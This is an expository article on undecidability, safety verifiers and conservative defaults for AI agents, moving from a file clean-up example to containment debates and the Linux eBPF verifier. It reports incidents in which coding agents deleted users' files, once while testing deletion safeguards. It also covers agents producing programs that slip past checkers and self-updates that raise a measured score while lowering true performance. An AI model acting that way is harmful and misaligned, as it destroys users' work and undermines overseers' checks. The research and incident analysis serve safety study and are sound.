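# Undecidability and conservative defaults in AI decision-making

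## Acting without a proof of safety: the problem and its terms

An AI system often has to act before anyone, including the system itself, can establish that the action is safe. One rule for this situation is a conservative default, under which the system does not take an action that nobody has shown to be safe and does something more limited instead, such as stopping or asking. Work on such rules draws on two areas of research. Results in computability theory, the branch of mathematics about what algorithms can and cannot do, limit what any checking procedure can establish about a program. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and software verification study what a system should do once it reaches those limits, and how much usefulness it loses by being careful.

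A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A developer's disk is full, so the developer asks a software agent (a language model that can issue commands on a computer) to run a clean-up script, wanting to lose only disposable files. The script reads folder names from a text file, one per line, and deletes each named folder from a directory called `scratch`. The agent can read the script, which is a dozen lines long and looks fine, but it cannot establish that running it will delete only disposable files. If the text file contains a blank line, the script adds an empty name to `scratch/` and deletes the whole directory. One of the listed folders may belong to a job that is still running, and another may contain a link to the developer's real work.

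These hazards are realistic. The blank line comes from a user study in *ShellVis* (2026), a paper on a programming tool for shell scripts. Participants had to judge a short script for deleting departed users' folders, and discovered that a stray blank line in the list would make it delete the folder containing everyone's folders. The link comes from an incident in September 2026. A developer reported in a since-deleted Reddit post, covered in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook Windows junctions (pointers to folders elsewhere) for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

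### The terms

Whether the agent may run the script depends first on a *safety property*, a precise statement of what a system must never do or must always do. For this script, the property might be "never delete a file outside `scratch`, and never delete a file that a running program has open". A "never" statement suits deletion because the harm happens at one identifiable moment and the script cannot undo it later. An agent that does nothing will never delete the wrong file, but it can still violate an "always" property, such as "always keep enough disk space free for the database to write".

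A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a system or a proposed action and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Many actions can be judged safe or unsafe. Willison (2025) quotes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, with which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. On a Unix system, `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking, and `~/` stands for the user's home directory, so any competent verifier would return "unsafe". It should return "unknown" for the clean-up script, because the script's list is still unread.

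Recent tools for agents allow for an undecided result in different ways. The verifier in *AgentBetta* (2026) returns PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, leaves a result unresolved when evidence collection fails, unless other evidence has already established harm. It does not treat missing evidence as proof of safety. One of the four verdicts in *AgentTrust* (2026), REVIEW, sends the action to a human or a second policy.

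An "unknown" result does not by itself determine what a system should do. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built two checks that handle the same kind of doubt in opposite ways. The check for shell commands lets a command through when it cannot tell whether an option is genuine. The check for file edits refuses an edit when it finds that the edit could apply in more than one place.

A *policy* says what an agent does in each situation, including when the verdict is "unknown". Under the *conservative default*, the agent takes only actions that have been shown to be safe, and otherwise uses the *fallback*, a constrained behaviour prepared in advance. For the clean-up script, the fallback could be to print the list of folders and wait for the developer, or to move the folders somewhere else instead of deleting them. Some refusals are also more helpful than others. The grading scheme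 in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) separates an informed refusal, which names the check that failed, from a vague one.

A verifier is *sound* if it never labels an unsafe action safe, and *complete* if it labels every safe action safe. A *false alarm* is the rejection of a safe action, and a *missed harm* is the acceptance of an unsafe one. If an agent uses a sound verifier and follows the conservative default of rejecting "unknown" actions, it accepts no action that breaks the stated property, but every safe action the verifier fails to recognise becomes a false alarm. If the agent accepts "unknown" actions instead, missed harms can occur even though the verifier has never given a wrong answer.

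ShellCheck, the usual checker for shell scripts, can produce both a false alarm and a missed harm on the same deletion command. In 2015 the updater for Steam, Valve's game store, could delete every file the user had permission to delete. The script worked out the path of its own folder, stored it in a variable, and hundreds of lines later deleted everything under that path. If the first step failed, the variable stayed empty and the path became the root of the disk. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues ran ShellCheck on several versions of the script. Its current release warns about the faulty line. It gives the same warning after a programmer has removed the danger by adding a test that the variable is not empty, so that warning is a false alarm. If one slash moves from the deletion line to the line that sets the variable, the fault remains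 but the warning disappears, which is a missed harm for anyone who takes the lack of a warning to mean the script is safe.

The same researchers' tool, SaSh, found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. SaSh is deliberately optimistic. It treats a command as successful unless the script tests for failure, and it reports only faults that appear even under favourable conditions, because almost any script is dangerous in some unusual environment. Its warnings are therefore worth heeding, but the absence of a warning does not prove that a script is safe, and a verifier that treated it as proof would be unsound.

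Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone. A checker that rejects every script is sound, and useless, since the disk stays full. A checker that accepts every script is complete and prevents nothing. Althoubi names the same two extremes and looks for settings between them, such as one that catches 95.8% of invalid commands at the price of rejecting 10% of valid ones. (Validity is a narrower matter than safety. The command that wiped the Mac was perfectly valid.)

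### Why a safety question stays open

An "unknown" can have four different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers every instance correctly. Suppose a script runs another program to completion and then deletes the home directory. Whether the script does harm depends on whether the other program ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Individual scripts can still be easy to judge, such as one that deletes three named files and stops. The remedy is therefore to restrict which scripts the agent may run. If they may only delete paths from an explicit list, with no loops or calls to other programs, a verifier can judge every case, but the restriction will exclude some scripts that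 the developer needs.

A question can also be decidable but *intractable*, meaning that answering it takes more time or memory than is available. In the Steam updater, Lazarek and colleagues counted 83 explicit branching points before the dangerous deletion. If each could go either way independently of the others, there would be about 10²⁵ paths through the script, and a checker that tried a billion per second would need roughly 300 million years. More computation helps with such questions, but directing it at the right paths helps more. SaSh first follows the paths that contain destructive commands, and it reported the Steam fault in 4.8 seconds. Finding one bad path is easier than proving the script safe, which requires a verifier to rule out a fault on every path, either one at a time or by an argument that covers many at once.

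No amount of computing helps when nobody has specified the safety property. The developer said "disposable", which may or may not include last week's logs. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives rule texts for a much simpler phrase, "permanent deletion", and even that needs a string of rulings. Emptying a file to zero bytes counts as permanent deletion, but overwriting it with new content or moving it does not. An earlier backup makes no difference. Removing temporary files also counts, so the clean-up script would break a ban on permanent deletion every time it worked correctly. The rule is precise, but it isn't the one this developer needs. Here the remedy is to clarify the goal, which only the people whose files are at stake can do.

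The remaining cause is a missing fact about the world. The property may be clear and the script short, but the agent does not know whether the list contains a blank line or whether a program still has files open in one of the folders. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes a case of the second problem from August 2026. Agents kept filling the temporary directory `/tmp`, so the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to build a mechanism that would give each agent a disposable part of it. The model replied that an agent left open in a terminal for a week could lose its files while still working.

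An agent that is missing facts can look for them or, failing that, ask. It can print the list and query the operating system about open files. But looking is a remedy only if it does no harm itself. Claude tested Guillemot's unfinished mechanism by running a real deletion command on the home directory, and the mechanism failed to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a week's work was lost with the directory.

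It helps an agent to know why it lacks a proof of safety. More computation might overcome a resource limit, but it would not supply unavailable evidence. *AgentBetta* separates the verdict from the diagnosis so that an agent can tell these two causes apart.

These remedies all reduce the number of open questions, but some remain. Computing budgets run out. The developer may be asleep, or may never have formed a view about last week's logs. A job can start in the seconds between the agent's check and the deletion. When a question stays open, the agent will still do something, even if it only waits, so some rule governs the "unknown" cases whether or not anyone chose it.

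A conservative default can only work when the verifier registers doubt. In the September incident, the agent mistook the junctions for folders without recognizing any uncertainty. If a verifier had made the same mistake and confidently judged the action safe, the default would not have blocked it.

### Checking a system and checking an action

A verifier can check once, before anyone uses a system, whether any run of it, on any input and in any environment, would break the safety property, or it can check each action just before the agent takes it, considering only that action and the current state of the disk.

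Deciding whether one action is safe is often far easier than proving the whole system safe. Before the clean-up script runs, a verifier has to allow for every line that the text file could contain. At the moment of deletion, the line has a known value, so the verifier can detect that the command would delete `scratch/` itself instead of a folder inside it. Such checks can also be fast. Althoubi's command check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds. However, each check covers only one action, while a proof about the whole system covers every run as long as the system and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

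*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts existing methods by when they check for safety. Checking the full plan lets the agent drop a bad plan before it has any irreversible effect, but many agents decide one step at a time and have no full plan to check. Checking at run time works for these agents but cannot cover steps they have not yet generated. Checking after the run is useful for audits but happens too late to prevent damage such as lost files.

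The case for checking an action beforehand is strongest when its failure would go unnoticed. Althoubi tested edits specified by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", on files whose contents had since shifted by one line. The edits corrupted 99.1% of the files without producing an error message. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a system that operates desktop software runs a check before every step that changes anything, including reversible steps, because a mistake may be impossible to undo later in the process. If the check fails, the system's immediate fallback is not to execute the step.

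Action checks can miss harm spread over several actions. In a two-line example from Lazarek and colleagues, the first command moves file `a` to `x.txt` and the second moves file `b` to `x.txt`. Both commands are ordinary, and neither is a permanent deletion under the rule texts above, but the second erases the contents of `a`. A checker can catch this only if it has the information, when the second command arrives, that `x.txt` holds the last copy of those contents.

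How hard an action is to verify also depends on what counts as one action. If the agent deletes folders one at a time, each check is small. If the action is "run the script", the verifier has to predict everything the script might do, which means checking a whole program. The September incident was of this second kind, since the agent had written the clean-up script itself, according to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. Under the rule texts in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, writing a deletion command into a script does not yet count as a deletion. A gate with those rules would have let the agent write the file, and would have had to check what the program does only when the agent asked to run it.

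## What the undecidability theorems prove about checking AI systems

When an agent asks to run a script it has written, the verifier has to predict what a whole program will do, and computability theory limits such predictions. Some researchers conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI, and others reply that engineers can work around the limits. Much of the disagreement is about which programs the theorems cover and which mistakes they make unavoidable.

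### From halting to harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops when run on a given input. A solution would have to finish and give the right answer for every program and input.

Suppose an algorithm, H, could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then use H inside another program, G, which takes the code of any program as its input. G runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. G then does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "stops" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When G is given its own code, H's output about G is therefore wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists. The Open Logic Project's *halting problem*, a textbook chapter, gives the proof in this form.

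This result extends to safety through the script from the previous section, which runs another program and then deletes the home directory. The general version runs any program M on any input w in isolation, then performs a forbidden action. It is unsafe exactly when M halts on w, so a verifier that correctly sorted all such programs into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This kind of argument, which turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, is called a reduction.

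Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never deletes the home directory" meets both conditions. A checker can decide whether a program "contains no deletion command" by reading the code, because that is a property of the text.

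The theorem still allows a verifier to confirm violations. If a program is going to perform a forbidden action, a verifier that runs it in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of its environment) will eventually see this happen. No procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may misbehave at the next one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which rules allow a finite piece of evidence to confirm a violation or to confirm compliance. For a plain prohibition, evidence can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance. For two other common rules, confidentiality and responsiveness, there are both violations and cases of compliance that no checkable evidence can confirm. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same report whatever the value of a secret. Two reports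 that agree so far may differ later, and a report that looks shorter may only be slow to finish. Responsiveness requires a program to eventually answer every request. An answer today doesn't guarantee an answer to the next request, and a missing answer may still arrive. Rules about what a program must always do can thus be harder to check than rules about what it must never do, even when they are worded just as clearly.

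### Whether anyone can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. They make the problem easier by assuming that someone has already written perfect rules about harm in a precise programming language. Containment then requires computing a function, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running R on D will harm anyone.

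They prove that no algorithm can compute this function for every program and input by using the two-line construction above, with "harm humans" as the forbidden action. This proof alone doesn't apply to one particular machine, so they add an assumption. They argue that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, meaning that it can run any program it receives as data. If this is true, its possible inputs include everything a universal Turing machine could be given, and it has at least one way of harming humans, then the question of whether R will do harm on input D includes every instance of the halting problem, and no algorithm can answer it for all D.

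"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" proves a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, because its definition of a control strategy requires letting every harmless action through. A superintelligence locked in a metal cage with no outside connection might harm nobody, but the cage would fail the definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The paper treats such isolation as forgoing the machine's benefits. The theorem therefore rules out error-free containment but doesn't determine which errors must occur. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best available outcome is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Those errors can all be false alarms, because a control strategy that blocks everything it can't prove harmless never misses a harm, as long as its proofs are right.

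The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a reply a month later, after press coverage had presented the paper as a refutation of AI safety research. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the reduction but disputes its relevance, because Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have formally verified software as complex as an operating system.

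CSER also rejects the assumption about universal machines, arguing that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that a person could in principle carry out any program, but nobody thinks this makes people unpredictable in principle.

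The reply's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is logically correct, but the behavior of a single fixed program can still be undecidable if it runs other programs given to it as input, as an ordinary interpreter for a programming language does. A coding agent with a command line can run whatever scripts it finds or writes, so predicting what it will do on every possible input includes the halting problem, however closely its developers study it. CSER's stronger point is that developers can choose not to build it that way. Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricted programs and thought them too limited for problems such as epidemics and climate change. The two sides therefore disagree about how much usefulness a restricted system would lose, and computability theory doesn't answer that.

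Individual cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled, as one of the original paper's examples has since shown. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that writes the most symbols before halting among machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm recognises busy beavers in general. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that mathematicians knew them only for machines with fewer than five states, and that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, though the general problem remains undecidable. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* describes the five-state case as possibly the last that anyone will settle.

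*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, still takes the stronger reading, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. CSER's objection applies here too. Even if a system is expressive enough to pose undecidable questions, some questions about it may still be decidable.

### Building systems that always halt

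If the difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, developers could build only programs that always halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and developed it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They start with a finite set of components and operations proven to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property, but it excludes many other safe systems.

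A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps for each input. Suppose that its input has a fixed length of L bits, and that a judge function, which also always halts, labels each input-output pair "acceptable" or "not acceptable". A verifier can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs, apply the judge to each pair and report "safe" only if every pair is acceptable. This procedure always ends with the right answer, so whether the network is safe under this judge is decidable.

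Checking every possible input is infeasible for most networks. A 10-bit input requires 1,024 checks, but an 80-bit input requires about 10²⁴, which would take roughly 38 million years at a billion checks per second. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, which is optimistic. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a scanned digit in a classic training set, has 6,272 bits at eight bits per pixel, and the number of possible images has almost 1,900 digits. Their proposal makes an undecidable question decidable, but the question remains intractable unless the network's structure offers a shortcut.

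Their more practical idea is to filter the network's outputs instead of verifying the network in advance. The system runs the network on the actual input and releases the output if the judge approves it. Otherwise, the system releases a conservative default, which is a dummy output that the judge is known to approve. This takes one check per use instead of 2^L checks in advance, and every released output satisfies the judge by construction.

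The guarantee depends on someone writing the judge function, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty, and on an acceptable dummy existing for every input. "No action" is acceptable for a system that sorts photographs, but may not be for one that is steering a vehicle. Using the dummy also reduces accuracy whenever the judge rejects an answer that would have been fine.

Loops can remove the guarantee that a computation halts. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it generates a special end marker, and nothing ensures that it will. Developers therefore cut it off after a fixed number of tokens, so each call halts. An agent puts the model inside another loop, in which software calls the model, carries out the command it returns, feeds back the result and repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Each call still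 halts, but the whole run may not, so a judge that waits for the final result may wait forever.

Applying the judge to every command helps only in part, because commands that pass individually can still cause harm in combination, as with the two `mv` commands in the previous section that together destroyed a file. Limiting the total number of steps restores decidability, because a loop that runs at most k times is a longer fixed computation. But if each step brings in L new bits from the world, there are 2^(kL) possible input sequences to check. Melo and colleagues are clear that halting doesn't make a system aligned with human wishes, but only makes the question of whether it is aligned answerable in principle.

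Pérez-Acle proves that limiting how long programs may run does little, in the worst case, to help a verifier work quickly. If programs may run for at most T steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for T steps in a sandbox. Suppose another checker always got the right answer much sooner by reading the code. Someone could then write a short program that runs this checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take nearly T steps on some of them, and a faster one must sometimes be wrong or abstain.

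The same argument also limits checkers for real computers, despite the common objection that the halting problem does not apply to machines with finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a checker can in principle follow it until a state repeats. But in the worst case, an always-correct checker needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to 2^m, and Pérez-Acle shows that it also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. Even 64 bits of memory allow more than 10¹⁹ states.

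### Neural networks and the three-way trade-off

Deployed language models have fixed input limits and finite numerical precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the model by itself. Agarwal (2026) concedes this in *No Certificate for Alignment* and, for such systems, relies instead on a 2017 proof by Katz, Barrett and colleagues that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given linear condition is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

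A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Once a verifier fixes which units are passing and which are blocking, the whole network becomes a linear function, and checking a linear condition on it is easy. The difficulty is that n units can have up to 2^n patterns of passing and blocking. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex could still settle many questions about these networks because it rules out huge numbers of patterns at once.

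Verifiers have since moved to much larger networks. They compete every year, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2022 competition included an image classifier, VGG-16, with about 138 million parameters, though the tools couldn't necessarily settle every question about it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses techniques from training very large language models to spread the work over several processors.

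Besides the size of the network, verification is limited by the need for a mathematical definition of the property being checked. A typical competition question is whether a classifier still labels an image correctly after someone adds a little noise to it. CORA, one of the tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), computes a geometric region guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce for such inputs. It can also check whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance. These properties have short mathematical definitions. Nobody has such a definition for "never deletes a file that the developer wanted to keep", so even a verifier that could process a large language model could not check that property.

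Agarwal combines the complexity result with Rice's theorem in a trilemma. No procedure for certifying AI systems can be at once sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time). A verifier that is both sound and complete gives the right verdict on every system, so it solves the underlying problem. No verifier can do this for programs in general, and none can do it for ReLU networks in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

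A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time. Methods that compute rough bounds on a network's output are sound and fast but leave some safe networks uncertified. Agarwal classifies scores from a reward model (a network trained to imitate human ratings) as complete and fast but not sound. However, such a score can also reject a system that behaves well, so it is complete only if good behavior is defined by the score itself.

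Agarwal's second argument, which is statistical, holds only for a verifier that is limited to submitting inputs and looking at outputs. A fast verifier of this kind can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between the two thresholds, so a verifier that never tests a number in that gap can't tell them apart. A verifier that can read the classifier's parameters only has to compare θ with 0.05.

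In the paper's own experiment, Agarwal trained a small network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. He checked it with interval bound propagation, which uses the weights to calculate limits on the output for a whole box of inputs at once. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region. Each certificate took only a small amount of arithmetic but covers infinitely many inputs, which contradicts the claim that finite evidence can never certify an infinite set of inputs. On larger boxes the result was inconclusive, and for the full region the calculated lower limit fell to 0.0002. That could be a false alarm, but the network had only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the condition somewhere. The trilemma still holds because it follows from the complexity results alone.

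### When the system changes itself

A certificate covers one version of a system, but some agents can rewrite their own code, prompts or training. A system that does nothing is plainly safe, but if an update rule replaces it with the two-line program above, its safety after the update depends on whether M halts. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every certified system and every update rule, whether the system will still be safe after its next update. This is Rice's theorem applied to the updated version.

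In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate. The update uses this copy to compute the gate's verdict on the update, then performs badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject". The task remains impossible if the gate can make random choices and only has to be right two times out of three, or if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Lean, a program for checking proofs, has verified the main theorems.

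The guarantees hold again if the gate evaluates a limited number of proposed updates, each for a limited time, because it can then simulate all of them. However, they then apply to the score the gate can measure, not to true performance. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each one raises the measured score but lowers true performance, so a gate that is perfectly reliable by its own measure would approve them all.

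*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a weaker, statistical requirement that allows the gate to make mistakes. Over an endless series of updates, the probabilities of accepting a harmful update must add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts one. The probabilities of accepting a good update must add up to infinity, so that improvement continues. The paper proves that meeting both conditions is impossible in some settings and possible in others, so an impossibility proof for perfect gates doesn't settle what an imperfect gate can achieve.

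Every strategy for keeping a changing system within checkable limits gives something up, with one exception that doesn't remove the limits:

- If developers allow only updates from a verified list, the system loses every improvement that is not on the list.
- If the system pauses for a new check after each update, it is unavailable during the check, which may still end in "unknown".
- If each update must come with a formal proof of safety, checking becomes cheap, but the system can't use a safe update until someone has found a proof.
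- If the agent plans only a few steps ahead, a verifier can explore all of its plans, but neither of them will foresee harm that comes later.
- If developers cut the agent off from networks and machinery, it can do little damage and also little work.
- If a second AI supervises the first, the first gives up nothing. The supervisor is another algorithm, though, and the theorems hold for all algorithms. It may catch many faults in practice, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust it.

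### How much depends on the worst case

All of these proofs construct a program that defeats the verifier. CSER remarks that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. To measure how often programs that are hard to check arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple model computer. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action, and most of those did so within the first few steps. Running each program for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

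In a separate run through all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, sound methods, which either gave a proven verdict or abstained, settled the safety question for 98.2% and were never wrong. This is only weak evidence that the theorems hardly matter for ordinary code, because programs made of random instructions are not much like those people or agents write, which tend to have loops, read files and wait for events. Pérez-Acle notes that a different mix of programs would give different rates and makes no claim about deployed agents.

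Hard cases can also arise without any intent to deceive. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. It is short and readable, and it passed every test up to a million steps, but no one can currently certify it. A question about one program has a definite answer, which a mathematician may yet find, so this isn't undecidability in the strict sense. But for a gatekeeper that has to decide today, the result is still "unknown".

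The worst case matters most when whatever writes the programs is also trying to get them past the checker. Such programs can be short and ordinary. Pérez-Acle built one against each of eight checkers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full time judged it correctly. The other seven failed at every limit, including one that simulated for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden command. An agent that has learned what a checker accepts could produce such programs without anyone intending it, and Moser and colleagues see their theorem as a formal version of that problem. Average failure rates on random programs offer little reassurance here, because the agent's programs are no longer a random sample.

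### The inference that survives

Any checker that always finishes and is sound, meaning that it never labels an unsafe program "safe", must fail to recognise at least one safe program. The proof needs no assumption about superintelligence. It uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the checker returns "safe", and otherwise stops. If the checker returned "safe", the program would be unsafe, so a sound checker must return something else. The program then stops without performing the forbidden action, so it is safe, but the checker has failed to recognise it as safe.

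If a sound checker must handle arbitrary code and always give an answer, and the property it checks concerns behaviour, it will therefore fail to label some safe programs "safe". A programmer could add a missed program to the checker as a special case, but the new checker would miss another. Pérez-Acle proves that every such checker misses infinitely many safe programs, and constructs one for each of four simple checkers. Each program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker that missed it. People accept such omissions in the checkers they use every day, some of which reject a lot of harmless code.

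A system that relies on a sound checker for arbitrary programs therefore needs a rule for the cases the checker can't clear. It could reject the program, run it in a sandbox, ask a human or accept the risk, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these. The theorem also doesn't establish how much is lost by rejection, because it concerns the number of safe programs a checker misses and not their value. The program in the proof only defeats the checker, so rejecting it loses nothing useful. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work with much less than perfect classification. It needs a checkable list that includes every program people require and excludes every harmful one, and it can accept or reject the remaining safe programs. Whether such a list exists depends on the job, but if it does, the gatekeeper can reject everything else without blocking any program people need.

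## Checkers that reject what they cannot prove safe

Linux runs a conservative checker whenever someone uses a mechanism called eBPF to add a small program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Companies use such programs to route network traffic, monitor performance and enforce security rules. An error in ordinary software usually stops only that software, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine. The checker, called the verifier, therefore examines each program before it runs and rejects any it can't prove safe. By Rice's theorem, it must also reject some safe programs.

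### Tracking a range instead of a value

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives a short example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program reserves 800 bytes of memory and writes two records there, one after the other. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u, and the program limits it to the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it can never go past byte u + (800 − u) = 800.

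The verifier runs before the program does, so the value of u is not available. For each value, the verifier keeps a range that is certain to contain it. The start of the second record is between 0 and 800, and so is its maximum length. Adding the two ranges puts the end of the record between 0 and 1,600. The end may therefore be outside the reserved memory, so the verifier rejects the program. The end could reach 1,600 only if u were 800 when the program computed the start and 0 when it computed the length. The verifier allows for this impossible case because it stores the two ranges separately and does not track that both depend on u.

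This technique is called *over-approximation*. The checker considers a set of possibilities that includes everything the program can do, and usually some things it can't. If every possibility in the set is safe, the program is safe. If any are unsafe, the checker rejects the program, whether the program is actually unsafe or the set is just too large. The method is sound but not complete, and it takes little compute because one addition of two ranges covers every value of u at once.

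A checker that tracked relations between values would accept this program. Cai and colleagues consider such methods impractical inside the kernel because they take too long and add too much code.

### How the eBPF verifier works

The verifier makes two passes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page. The first pass checks the order in which instructions can run and rejects a program that contains, for example, an unreachable instruction. The second pass follows the possible paths from the program's first instruction, simulating each instruction on ranges and other descriptions of values.

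An eBPF program has 11 registers, slots that each hold one 64-bit number. For every register, the verifier records whether the program has written to it yet and whether it holds an ordinary number or a pointer (a memory address). The verifier rejects a program that reads a register it has not written to. If a program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number, which the program may not use as an address.

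For each number, the verifier records the smallest and largest possible values and any bits it is certain of. A byte read from a network packet is between 0 and 255. If the program multiplies it by 14, the verifier computes that the result is at most 3,570 and that its last bit is 0, because 14 is even.

Tests in the program narrow these ranges. After a test for whether a value is greater than 8, its minimum is 9 on the path where the test passes and its maximum is 8 on the other. Programmers add such tests to get their code accepted. For example, a program may read bytes 12 and 13 of a packet if it has first tested that the packet contains at least 14 bytes. Without the test, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet on that network is long enough. The programmer can't prove how long future packets will be, but the test makes the program safe whatever their length.

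Combining several descriptions of the same value can lose information too. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the verifier, as of Linux 7.1-rc1, keeps four ranges and one pattern of known bits for each register. In one of the paper's examples, the range allows 10 to 14 and the bit pattern allows only 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both, but the verifier compares just the outer limits and the leading bits of the two descriptions, so it ends up with a range of 10 to 13.

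The number of paths can double at every branch. To save work, the verifier abandons a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. It also stops after exploring one million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. The limit applies to simulated instructions, so a fairly short program with many paths can reach it. Other limits apply to such things as consecutive branches and nested calls. These limits ensure that the verifier finishes, but they can also make it reject a program just for being complicated. According to the same document, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

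### Rewriting safe programs to get them accepted

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects to find out what programmers do after a false alarm. They found 72 changes developers had made because the verifier rejected a program, and confirmed that every original program was safe. They collected only changes related to verifier problems, so the number doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

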